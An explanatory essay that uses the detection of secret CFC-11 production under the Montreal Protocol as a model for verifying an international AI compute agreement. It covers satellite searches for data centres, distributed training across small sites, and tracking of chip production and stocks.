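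The stratosphere changes later than the air near the ground. The single box also leaves out this lag, which makes the increase look larger than it is. Montzka and colleagues used three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere in each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, and set how long air takes to move between them. A more detailed model with 12 boxes gave almost the same emissions for 2014–2016.

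The lifetime of CFC-11 is uncertain, with a likely range of 43 to 67 years, but this has little effect on the estimated increase in emissions. If the lifetime is 52 years, the best estimate at the time, both one-box results rise by about 10 Gg, to 64 and 83 Gg, and the increase between them stays at about 19 Gg. Montzka and colleagues found that the whole range of lifetimes adds only 1.5 Gg to the uncertainty of the increase. They could therefore be fairly confident that emissions had risen without knowing exactly how large emissions were in either period.

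An extra 13 Gg a year is also very little gas on a global scale. At 24 Gg per ppt, it adds about 0.5 ppt a year, or roughly 0.2% of the CFC-11 already in the air. Two flasks filled together at the same site typically differ by 0.25 ppt. No single sample could have revealed the violation, which became clear only in averages from many sites over several years.

### Whether the circulation had changed

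The slower decline could have had an innocent cause. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 in the stratosphere, so a change in the exchange of air between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere can slow the decline at ground level even if emissions don't increase. Such a change was plausible because other researchers had documented recent changes in atmospheric circulation, and a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that affects winds worldwide, occurred in late 2015 and early 2016.

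To test this explanation, Montzka and colleagues simulated the years from 2000 in two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, using reconstructions of the actual winds. When they kept emissions at the 2012 level, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one, so the winds could not explain the whole slowdown. When they added the full increase of 13 Gg a year, the concentration fell too slowly. Most of this second mismatch went away when they repeated the winds of 2012 in every later year, which suggests that the real winds had caused part of the slowdown. They concluded that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate.

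The difference between the hemispheres was stronger evidence that emissions had risen, because it did not grow in any run with constant emissions, whichever model and winds the team used. Slower mixing across the equator could also have widened the difference, but only if the mixing time had increased from 1.1 to 1.7 years. The team checked this against HCFC-22 and another refrigerant, HFC-134a, and found no sign that the mixing time had changed by even 10%. The difference was less useful for estimating how much emissions had risen. In the runs with rising emissions, it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the measured difference, depending partly on where the team assumed the emissions occurred.

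Later work suggests that the original estimate was about right. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) combined the data from both networks, corrected each year's emissions for the effect of the winds, and found an increase of 13 ± 7 Gg a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2018. The winds had added to the apparent increase, but by less than the team had feared in 2018, and Chipperfield and colleagues now consider it unlikely that the winds accounted for half of that increase. The uncertainty is still large. The ± figures are one standard deviation, which puts the corrected increase slightly less than two standard deviations above zero. The case for a violation therefore also depends on the hemispheric gap and the Mauna Loa samples.

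The corrections also show why scientists could not have relied on a single year of data. A regular reversal of the winds high above the equator typically biases the emissions estimate for one year by about 6 Gg, and sometimes by 10 Gg, almost as much as the violation. Most of this error cancels over three to five years, so waiting for more data made the finding much more reliable, but it also gave the violators more time.

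The 2018 team had to consider other innocent sources. Air trapped in old polar snow from before industrial production contains no measurable CFC-11, which rules out a natural source. Factories can make some by accident while producing HCFC-22, but the team expected the amount to be small and the makers to capture most or all of it. Old foam could have begun to leak faster, but the leak rate would have had to roughly double in 15 years, which the team thought improbable. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

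### Locating part of the source

Remote stations are good for measuring the global total because no nearby source distorts their readings, but this also makes them poor at showing where a gas comes from. To find the source, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations downwind of industrial regions, Gosan on South Korea's Jeju Island and Hateruma on a small island in southern Japan.

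At a station like Gosan in Korea, the concentration stays near the global background until polluted air arrives, then jumps. Chipperfield and colleagues report that these jumps grew from 2013 onward, with some reaching 50 to 70 ppt, about a hundred times the rise that a year of the extra emissions caused in the global average. The violation was therefore obvious in Korea when the wind blew from the source, even though it was barely measurable in Antarctica.

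To turn the jumps into a map of emissions, researchers first subtract the background. They then use weather data to calculate which areas each parcel of air crossed and how much an emission from each area would have raised the reading at the station. Next they draw up an initial map of emissions, based for example on what they know about industry, and calculate the readings it would produce. They adjust this map until the calculated readings match the real ones, while limiting how far it can move from the initial version. Without this limit, the calculation could assign absurd values to areas whose emissions barely affect the station's readings.

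The simulated winds are the largest source of uncertainty, and measurement errors are almost negligible by comparison. Four research groups therefore made the calculation separately, each with its own statistical method. Between them, they used two models of how gas travels and two sets of weather data. All four found that emissions had risen in eastern China, and found no significant rise in western Japan or on the Korean peninsula.

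Annual emissions from eastern China roughly doubled between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, increasing by 7 ± 3 Gg. The same groups later widened the uncertainty to ± 4 Gg. The largest increases were in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Another team, using air samples from Taiwan and a different method, found an increase of 7 ± 5 Gg for slightly different years. This agreement is reassuring because the second result did not depend on the Gosan data.

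Producers can ship CFC-11 to foam makers elsewhere, so emissions of the gas do not necessarily show where it was made. Other gases helped to locate production. Manufacturers usually make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process often also yields CFC-12, a related refrigerant. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride rose from 6.0 Gg a year in 2011–2012 to 10.9 Gg in 2014–2017 and then fell back. Its CFC-12 emissions stayed level until 2016, even though they might have been expected to fall as old equipment leaked its last gas. They then dropped almost to zero. Both patterns are consistent with secret production in the region but do not prove it, because many other industries also release carbon tetrachloride.

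### What the stations could not see

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that eastern China accounted for 60 ± 40% of the global increase. They think emissions probably also rose in places the stations do not cover. Eastern China's share of the later fall in emissions was similar, at 60 ± 30%, which supports this view. But both ranges are wide, and on the first estimate eastern China could have accounted for anywhere from a fifth of the increase to all of it. Nobody has identified another source region, and the air data alone cannot establish that there was one.

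A station can usually help locate emissions within about 1,000 km. Most suitable stations are in or near rich industrial countries, which leaves most of Africa, South America and large parts of Asia out of range. Even within China, the analysis covered only nine eastern provinces and cities, home to about 35% of the population. A station at Shangdianzi, near Beijing, might have helped, but local contamination had made its data unavailable from mid-2011. Researchers in China also collected weekly air samples in flasks at seven sites, but weekly sampling misses too many passing plumes to map emissions in detail.

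The researchers could rule out a few other places as the main source. Emissions from the United States were falling up to 2014, and pollution peaks at a station in Ireland suggested that north-western Europe's emissions were falling too. A two-month aircraft campaign over northern India in 2016 collected 175 samples, from which scientists estimated that the country emitted about 1.7 Gg a year. That is too little to have been a major cause of the global rise, although one summer of flights cannot show whether India's emissions were changing.

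In a later case, regional data could not establish where a rise in emissions came from. Global emissions of HCFC-141b, another gas used to blow foam, rose by about 3 Gg a year between 2017 and 2020. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* estimates that eastern China caused a third of this increase, but the uncertainty was so large that the region could have caused all of it or none. The CFC-11 violation was easier to locate because a large part of it happened to be upwind of Gosan.

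The parties have been trying to improve coverage ever since. They have adopted at least five decisions related to monitoring, starting in 2019, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Global and regional atmospheric monitoring of controlled substances* and the Secretariat's later documents show. One of them, *Decision XXXIII/4*, welcomed a paper by the treaty's scientists on how to close the gaps. In slides for the parties, the Secretariat says that new stations should ideally be within 1,000 to 2,000 km of the regions they are meant to monitor.

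Progress on new monitoring stations has been slow. In November 2025 the parties asked the Ozone Secretariat, in *Decision XXXVII/1*, to continue evaluating possible sites, and asked the treaty's fund for developing countries to consider the cost of building and running stations. By the time of its 2026 progress report, *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol*, the Secretariat had developed an online tool for estimating those costs and was still assessing sites. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, describes the mismatch between measured and reported emissions of HFCs, a newer group of refrigerants, as one of the more contentious issues at the 2025 meeting. Some governments may be less keen on new stations now that they know stations can reveal unreported emissions.

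Scientists have sometimes expanded monitoring faster than the treaty process has. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* (2024) describes two newer sites in Zhejiang province, one on a university campus in Hangzhou and the other on a mountain, that are more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from eastern China. However, both are in China, so other countries do not control them as they do Gosan and Hateruma.

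### Why CFC-11 left such good evidence

Five properties of the gas made it possible to detect the violation from outside:

- It lasts for decades, so each year's illegal emissions added to those of the year before. NOAA did not have to catch anyone in the act.
- It mixes worldwide. A dozen stations were enough to show that something was wrong, even though none of them was near the source.
- It has a known baseline. There is no natural CFC-11, and decades of measurements had established how fast the concentration was falling, although the leak from old foam was less certain.
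- Nobody can recall it. The makers could stop production when they heard about the measurements, but they could not remove what they had already released.
- Outsiders can measure it without consent. South Korea and Japan needed no permission from China to sample the air that reached their own islands.

No known sign of AI training has all five. A satellite may be able to detect waste heat without the owner's consent, but neither heat nor electricity use builds up from year to year, and a site with 10,000 H100s draws only a few millionths of the world's electricity supply, too little to show up in a global total. Buildings and chips last, and chip makers' sales records could provide a baseline. But an owner can disguise a building, and outsiders usually need someone's cooperation to see the records or trace the chips. The trained model may last longest, and its owner could not recall leaked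 copies, but outsiders cannot measure a model that stays secret. Without a worldwide measurement that could reveal a breach, inspectors would have to search for individual sites before they had any evidence of one.

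## Finding hidden data centres from outside

An AI data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which it has to release outdoors. The cooling equipment is usually big enough to see from orbit, and a satellite operator can photograph it without the host state's permission. Heat and cooling equipment are therefore the nearest AI counterpart to the CFC-11 that drifted to Korea. But each satellite image covers a limited area, so someone has to decide where to look.

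Satellites can at least give earlier warning than air sampling. NOAA could detect CFC-11 only after someone had made and released it, whereas satellite images can show builders clearing land and putting up roofs long before a large data centre is running. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says a warning should ideally come before a state gains a meaningful advantage from cheating, and images of construction could come early enough.

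### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute maps AI data centres from public sources. Its researchers find leads in news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then study permits and more detailed images. They look for a combination of features that warehouses and factories lack: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a similar building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. The features of data centres vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors because of the heat.

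Cooling matters most because it indicates how much power the site uses, as Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain told the reporter for 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The calculation has two steps:

computing power draw = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power draw = computing power draw × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling units also have to remove. The peak overhead is the whole site's maximum power divided by the maximum power of its computers. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. The researchers estimated the capacity of one unit from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which show how capacity varies with the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans.

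A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by a standard engineering rule. A site with that much cooling could run about 200,000 H100s.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. When it could compare the estimate with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors might be larger at a new site. They also have to identify the equipment correctly.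 At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

An error of a factor of two in estimating a site's power draw hardly affects the search for the site, but it makes it harder to prove that the owner exceeded a cap on computing capacity. A site estimated to draw 10 MW might hold 5,000 H100s or 20,000, so it could be above or below the cap. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so analysts need to know which type the site uses. Epoch AI often infers this from estimates of what each company owns, but that would be little help with a secret site whose owner is unknown.

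On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from its estimate of 15% a year earlier. This suggests that outsiders can find a great deal without secret sources. The remaining capacity may be missing from the map without being hidden, because the map mostly covers the United States and gives priority to the largest sites. Epoch AI says that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Inspectors under a treaty could at least cross the declared sites off their map and investigate what was left.

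### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how detection changes as a site gets smaller. Their results for a site that nobody is trying to hide are roughly as follows:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Other places that have it | Prospects for a satellite search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | Good |
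| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings | Almost none |

The largest of these sites stands out because it has more cooling than buildings of its size usually do. About 10,000 H100s fit into roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is a good reason to look more closely. At 1,000 H100-equivalents this mismatch disappears, and at 100 the installation fits inside a shipping container.

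The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 MW is weaker than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to tell data centres from other buildings. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible, because a classifier that could find half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

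Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total sample size or the number of sites above 10 MW, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If there were ten large sites, a program that normally misses one in five would still find them all about 11% of the time. The program would have to find about 300 large sites without a miss to give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. They also do not report how often it mistakes other buildings for data centres. If it mistook 1% of them, a search of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms.

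They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis and more effort might reveal smaller sites. But some large sites may be harder to recognise than the figure implies. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI found some of Amazon's sites in Mississippi because a newspaper had reported on them and its researchers already knew what Amazon's buildings looked like. It expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

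Electricity records could fill some of the gaps. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings' loads rise and fall. An electricity company would certainly notice a steady 10 MW customer, but it might also supply smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines with similar loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. For a 0.1 MW data centre, there are millions of possible matches in the United States, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

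Thermal images can show whether a site is active. In December 2025, the satellite company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre resolution image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, and said it revealed activity in near real time. An inspector might use such an image to check whether a supposedly idle site was idle. But the Rockdale data centre mines bitcoin, and its heat would look much the same if it were training an AI model.

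### When the owner is hiding the site

All these estimates assume that the owner does not try to avoid detection. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The smaller site could break the strictest proposed limit in little more than a day, and the larger could break even the loosest in about four months.

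Their conclusion concerns what outsiders cannot rule out, and they say the effects of concealment need more study. But they give reasons to expect concealment to weaken several methods at once. A site with its own generators may not appear in the electricity company's records. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from an underground site, but only if someone already suspects the site and places them nearby.

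Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records because the two methods can fail independently. If each method misses half of all sites and the misses are unrelated, only a quarter of sites escape both. But a careful violator would plan against both methods, perhaps by building underground with a separate power supply. The misses would then be related, and more than a quarter of sites might escape both.

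The main counterargument is that intelligence agencies have more sources than academics do. They can combine images with intercepted communications, financial records and informants, any of which might show where to point the satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that this could reveal smaller sites, but say that public information does not show how much smaller. This is a reasonable argument for expecting real detection to be better than the published estimates, but it does not provide a number that an agreement's designers could plan around.

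Secret evidence is also less useful in a dispute. Scientists published the CFC-11 measurements, and other teams could check them. An intelligence agency that finds a rival's data centre may not want to explain how. It could still give inspectors the location, if the agreement allows them to visit an undeclared site at short notice.

Governments would then have to decide how much doubt to accept. An article in War on the Rocks draws a comparison with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which the American and Soviet positions on inspections reflected political judgements about acceptable uncertainty. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed the most intrusive verification. The parties to an AI agreement could make a similar compromise by limiting only training runs that need a very large site, but this would allow smaller runs that they might consider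 dangerous.

### Training across many small sites

So far, we have assumed that the chips for a forbidden run are all in one place. Splitting them between several sites does not necessarily hide them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen sites that would still average more than 800 MW each. Detection becomes much harder when each site is small enough to pass for an ordinary business.

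Until recently, slow connections made it impractical to split training across distant sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the traffic by giving each site its own copy of the model. The sites train separately for up to 500 steps, then average their changes and continue from the result. Later versions also compress what the sites send. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described one that cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. He also pointed out that much AI policy assumes regulators can control AI by watching large data centres.

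Developers have since trained fairly large models over the internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). A changing group of 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained it in 40 days. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place. It used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the standard formula of six operations per parameter for each piece of text. That is above the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring, but about a fortieth of the level at which they would ban training.

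*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and that on standard tests it matched a model trained in a single data centre. The largest published run using DiLoCo-type methods is Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That is almost half the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow.

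Nobody was hiding these runs, and they were small. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. The compute in such runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that the projects could gather enough hardware to catch up this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling.

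If an agreement sets a fixed limit, how close distributed training runs are to that limit matters more than how close they are to the frontier. At 20-fold growth a year, the largest distributed runs double in size in less than three months. At that rate, it would take little time to get from Covenant-72B to the strictest proposed limit.

Rahman simulated violations in which every site stays at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which Scher and colleagues would require registration. Heat and power monitoring would not find such sites. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The cost rises steeply because combining the sites' work becomes less efficient as their number grows. These figures are extrapolated far beyond published experiments, and those for the largest runs are the most uncertain. But even if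 the smallest run cost ten times as much as estimated, a state or a large company could afford it.

Finding one of these sites may not prove a violation, because the site might be lawful by itself and its owner could deny any connection with the others. By contrast, the existence of an undeclared large data centre could be a violation in itself.

The obvious response is to register smaller clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because older chips with a lot of memory are especially useful for this kind of training. MIRI, where Rahman works, says the change would force a violator to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost. Rahman puts the increase at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers lowering the permitted cluster size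 further, but warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

Internet providers could look for the traffic between sites, but Rahman rates this method very low because the data is encrypted and can fit within an ordinary broadband connection. Rahman prefers chip registries, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. MIRI thinks such measures would make it highly unlikely that a violator could keep a large network secret, since technicians would have to visit every site. This argument seems more convincing for a company than for a state. Rahman rates registries and inspections only medium against a state, and whistleblowers low.

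### Whether anything adds the sites together

The CFC-11 makers were scattered too. This helped them evade inspectors but didn't hide them from NOAA, because the atmosphere mixed their emissions. Ten plants that each caused 1 Gg of emissions would have raised the global concentration as much as one that caused 10 Gg.

A violator can reduce the chance of being caught by splitting a data centre into smaller sites, because searchers have to find each one separately. Suppose that searchers have a 90% chance of finding a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner divides it into ten sites and the searchers have a 10% chance of finding each, their chance of finding at least one is 65%. If the owner divides it into a hundred sites and the chance for each is 0.1%, their chance of finding at least one is about 10%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that finding one site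 doesn't affect the chance of finding another. Splitting also gives searchers more sites to find, so it helps the violator only if each site becomes much harder to find.

Finding one site would also expose only a small part of the network, though evidence there might lead inspectors to the rest. Rahman notes that training runs using the newest methods can continue after losing some sites, and therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

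National electricity use is the most obvious candidate for a total that includes every site. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that data centres use 4–5% of American electricity, and a forecast of 9–17% by 2030. The United States uses roughly 500 GW on average, so the difference between 4% and 5% is about 5 GW, as much as 500 sites of 10 MW each would use. One hidden site with 100,000 H100s would add about 0.02% to the national total.

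The extra CFC-11 raised global emissions by about a quarter, a much larger share than a hidden data centre would add to a country's electricity use. Raising the electricity use of American data centres by as much would take between five and six million hidden H100s, and lawful use is growing so fast that even this might not stand out. Electricity figures also come from the utilities and government of the country under suspicion, so a state that wanted to hide a data centre could change them.

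Smaller electricity totals might be more useful. A few data centres could noticeably raise the total in a country that uses little electricity. Within a larger country, inspectors could compare the power leaving a substation with what its known customers use, and investigate any large difference. This could reveal a group of small sites in one district even if nobody recognised the buildings. But inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, and the method would miss sites that generate their own power or are spread thinly across many districts.

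None of these measurements would give a worldwide total for AI, as atmospheric measurements did for CFC-11. A count of the advanced chips that factories have made is more promising, because spreading the chips across many buildings does not change it.

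## Counting what was made: CFC-11 banks and AI chips

Inspectors who know how many chips the factories have made can subtract the ones they have located and see how many are missing. This is a material balance, and it takes the same form for almost any product:

missing amount = opening stock + production + imports − exports − recorded losses − stock found

Every term on the right has some error, and a violator can hide any amount smaller than the combined error. Suppose a chemical company's books show 1,000 tonnes in its tanks, and its gauges can be wrong by 5%, or 50 tonnes. If a thief takes 13 tonnes, gauge error could explain the discrepancy. Better gauges would reduce the amount a thief could take unnoticed, but some error would remain.

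### A stock too uncertain to audit

The bank of old CFC-11 is spread across building walls, refrigerators and rubbish dumps all over the world, so nobody can measure it directly. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an analysis that combined industry data with air measurements and put the bank at between 900 and 2,300 Gg in 2018. The unexplained emissions were about 13 Gg a year, less than 1% of the width of that range.

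The same uncertainty affects estimates of the yearly leak. If, for illustration, 3% of the bank escaped each year, a bank of 900 Gg would release 27 Gg and a bank of 2,300 Gg would release 69 Gg. NOAA's team estimated actual emissions at 67 Gg a year for 2014–2016. Old foam could account for all of that if the bank was large, but the smaller bank would leave 40 Gg a year unexplained.

Inventories could not confirm that the breach had ended, either. Emissions in 2019 were still above what the pre-2010 bank should have released, but Chipperfield and colleagues could only estimate the excess at between 1 and 50 Gg a year.

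Comparing one year with another avoids much of this problem. If the bank estimate is 500 Gg too high, it is too high in both years, so most of the error cancels. This works only if the leak from old products changes slowly and predictably, and not everyone accepts that it does.

### Whether old foam caused the rise

Chipperfield and colleagues concluded that the bank did not cause the increase. They relied on two analyses, which both suggested that faster leaks from old products were an unlikely explanation, and on several kinds of evidence for new production in eastern China. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress* that old foam caused part of the rise and that other researchers have overestimated the secret production.

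Liu and colleagues work forwards from industry records. They take the CFC-11 that went into each year's products and estimate how much escaped during manufacture, during use, when someone threw the product away, and later from landfill. The share of products still in use after t years is

share in use = exp(−((t + 0.5) ÷ u)^β)

where u is roughly the average lifespan and β determines how closely individual lifespans cluster around it. For insulation boards they take β as 6 worldwide. Earlier researchers had assumed that such boards last 25, 50 or 75 years. Liu and colleagues give results for both 50 and 38 years.

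The choice of average lifespan makes a large difference. For boards installed in 1985, when CFC-11 production was near its peak, the formula puts 5% out of use by 2015 if the average lifespan is 50 years, and 23% if it is 38. An intact board leaks only about 1% of its gas a year in the model, but demolishing it can release much more at once. A wave of demolition could therefore raise emissions even while the bank as a whole was shrinking.

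The share of gas that escapes at that point is very uncertain, with published estimates ranging from 20% to 100%. Liu and colleagues calculate that the products discarded each year between 2014 and 2018 contained up to 65 Gg of CFC-11, and that products still in use leaked about 13 Gg a year. Total emissions would be about 26 Gg a year if 20% of the discarded gas escaped, and 78 Gg if all of it did. Measured emissions lie between these two figures.

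| | Air measurements | Liu and colleagues' model with no secret production |
|---|---|---|
| World emissions, 2014–2018 | 69 ± 10 Gg a year | 43 Gg a year (26–56) |
| Rise in China from 2008–2012 | 7 ± 4 Gg a year (eastern China, to 2014–2017) | 3 Gg a year (whole country, to 2014–2018) |
| Fall in China by 2019 | 10 ± 3 Gg a year (eastern China, from 2014–2017) | 1 Gg a year (whole country, from 2017) |

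The range of 26 to 56 Gg comes from running the model 10,000 times with randomly varied lifespans and leak rates. It is probably too narrow, because Liu and colleagues held fixed the share of CFC-11 released at disposal, saying its range is not known well enough. They also say that adjusting lifespans or releases at disposal could make the model match the measured trend. This makes old foam a possible explanation, but a model that can be adjusted this much could match many different trends.

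Evidence from Europe partly supports them. Air measurements found elevated CFC-11 emissions over Belgium and parts of its neighbours between 2013 and 2021, and nobody has found signs of secret production there. In China, most CFC-11 foam went into appliances, which wear out sooner than buildings, so a rise in emissions in the 2010s is plausible.

The fall in emissions is harder to explain by the disposal of old refrigerators. Global emissions dropped by 18 Gg in 2019, the year after the violation became public, and there is no obvious reason why demolition would have slowed so suddenly around the world. One estimate for all of China shows a smaller fall, from 13.9 Gg in 2017 to 10.9 Gg in 2019, which is closer to the model. But a change in illegal production explains both the timing and the size of the global drop much better than a change in disposal does.

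Liu and colleagues accept that secret production took place, but its size is still disputed. Emissions are a poor guide to the amount produced because foam traps much of the gas. In their middle scenario, small plants made 25 Gg a year from 2014 to 2018, which raised emissions by only 3 to 8 Gg a year, depending on the type of foam. Total secret production in that scenario is 135 Gg. The treaty's technology panel estimated 320 to 700 Gg. Liu and colleagues' worst case is 1,100 Gg, though they think it less plausible.

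Liu and colleagues prefer the lower figures partly because Chinese inspectors found so little in 2018, which is weak evidence given how late the search began. The Chipperfield panel's explanation of the rise therefore seems better, but Liu and colleagues give good reasons to doubt any precise figure for how much the violators made.

### Raw materials for CFC-11 and for chips

Inspectors can sometimes avoid the uncertainty about a finished product by counting its raw material. Making one molecule of CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride takes one molecule of carbon tetrachloride, so a producer needs at least 1.12 tonnes of it for every tonne of CFC-11. Secret production of 25 Gg a year would have used at least 28 Gg of carbon tetrachloride. If the authorities had known who made and bought all carbon tetrachloride, they would have had a good chance of noticing the secret production.

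The CFC-11 plants themselves were easier to miss. Liu and colleagues describe two likely ways of making the gas. One is a large factory with a capacity of about 50 Gg a year, and the other is very small plants that each make 0.1 to 2 Gg a year of low-grade CFC-11, which was good enough for foam. Making 25 Gg a year would take 13 to 250 of these small plants. During their 2018 campaign, Chinese inspectors seized 177.6 tonnes of raw material for CFC-11, about six times the amount of CFC-11 they seized.

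However, carbon tetrachloride has lawful uses as a feedstock. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, its global emissions have also been higher than expected for many years and did not fall significantly between 2010 and 2019. They did not clearly rise and fall with CFC-11 emissions, except in eastern China.

The two newer stations in Zhejiang province can detect leaks of carbon tetrachloride, but a carefully run plant leaks little, and air samples can't show who bought the rest of the chemical. To find that out, inspectors would need sales records from the makers and proof of use from the buyers.

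AI chips have a much narrower supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates both the manufacture of the processors and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

The separate layers would let inspectors check one count against another. Each type of AI chip needs a fixed amount of HBM. If the memory makers had sold enough HBM for five million chips and the packaging plants reported four million, someone would have to explain the difference. A violator would have to consistently falsify the records of several companies in different countries.

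Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Their plan would forbid transfers to anyone outside the agreement unless the parties approved them, and would require any factory that inspectors could not track to stop production. They expect this to be technically sufficient today, because nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips. That could change if dangerous systems come to need so little compute that simpler chips are enough. Even then, they expect a secret chip factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplies.

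Such tracking also depends on knowing who the customers are. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the American think tank IFP, describes how Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits) from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. TSMC's production figures could have been accurate throughout. Comparing production with sales would have shown nothing missing, because the dies had been sold. A later US rule aims to prevent similar sales by requiring chip factories to investigate their customers more thoroughly.

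### Why existing stocks are harder to control

New chips have to come from a few known factories, where inspectors can record them before anyone can hide them. If inspection fails, the parties can stop production. Neither option exists for chips that buyers already own. These may have changed hands several times, and the only records may be those that sellers kept for their own purposes.

An error in the opening declaration therefore carries over into every later balance. If a state leaves 50,000 chips off its first list and inspectors accept it, every later count will add up without them. Under the Montreal Protocol, an error in the estimated bank has persisted in much the same way, and researchers still disagree about how much CFC-11 went into buildings forty years ago.

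A government that expects a treaty also has time to buy chips before it takes effect, which breaks no rule. According to IFP, news of planned American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaked almost six months before they took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. An AI treaty would probably take longer than that to negotiate, and much of the world would know about the negotiations.

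The recorded losses are another weak point. Chips break and owners replace old models. If owners reported scrapping 3% of 20 million chips in a year, a state could hide some working chips among those 600,000. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring owners to hand over scrapped chips or destroy them in front of an inspector.

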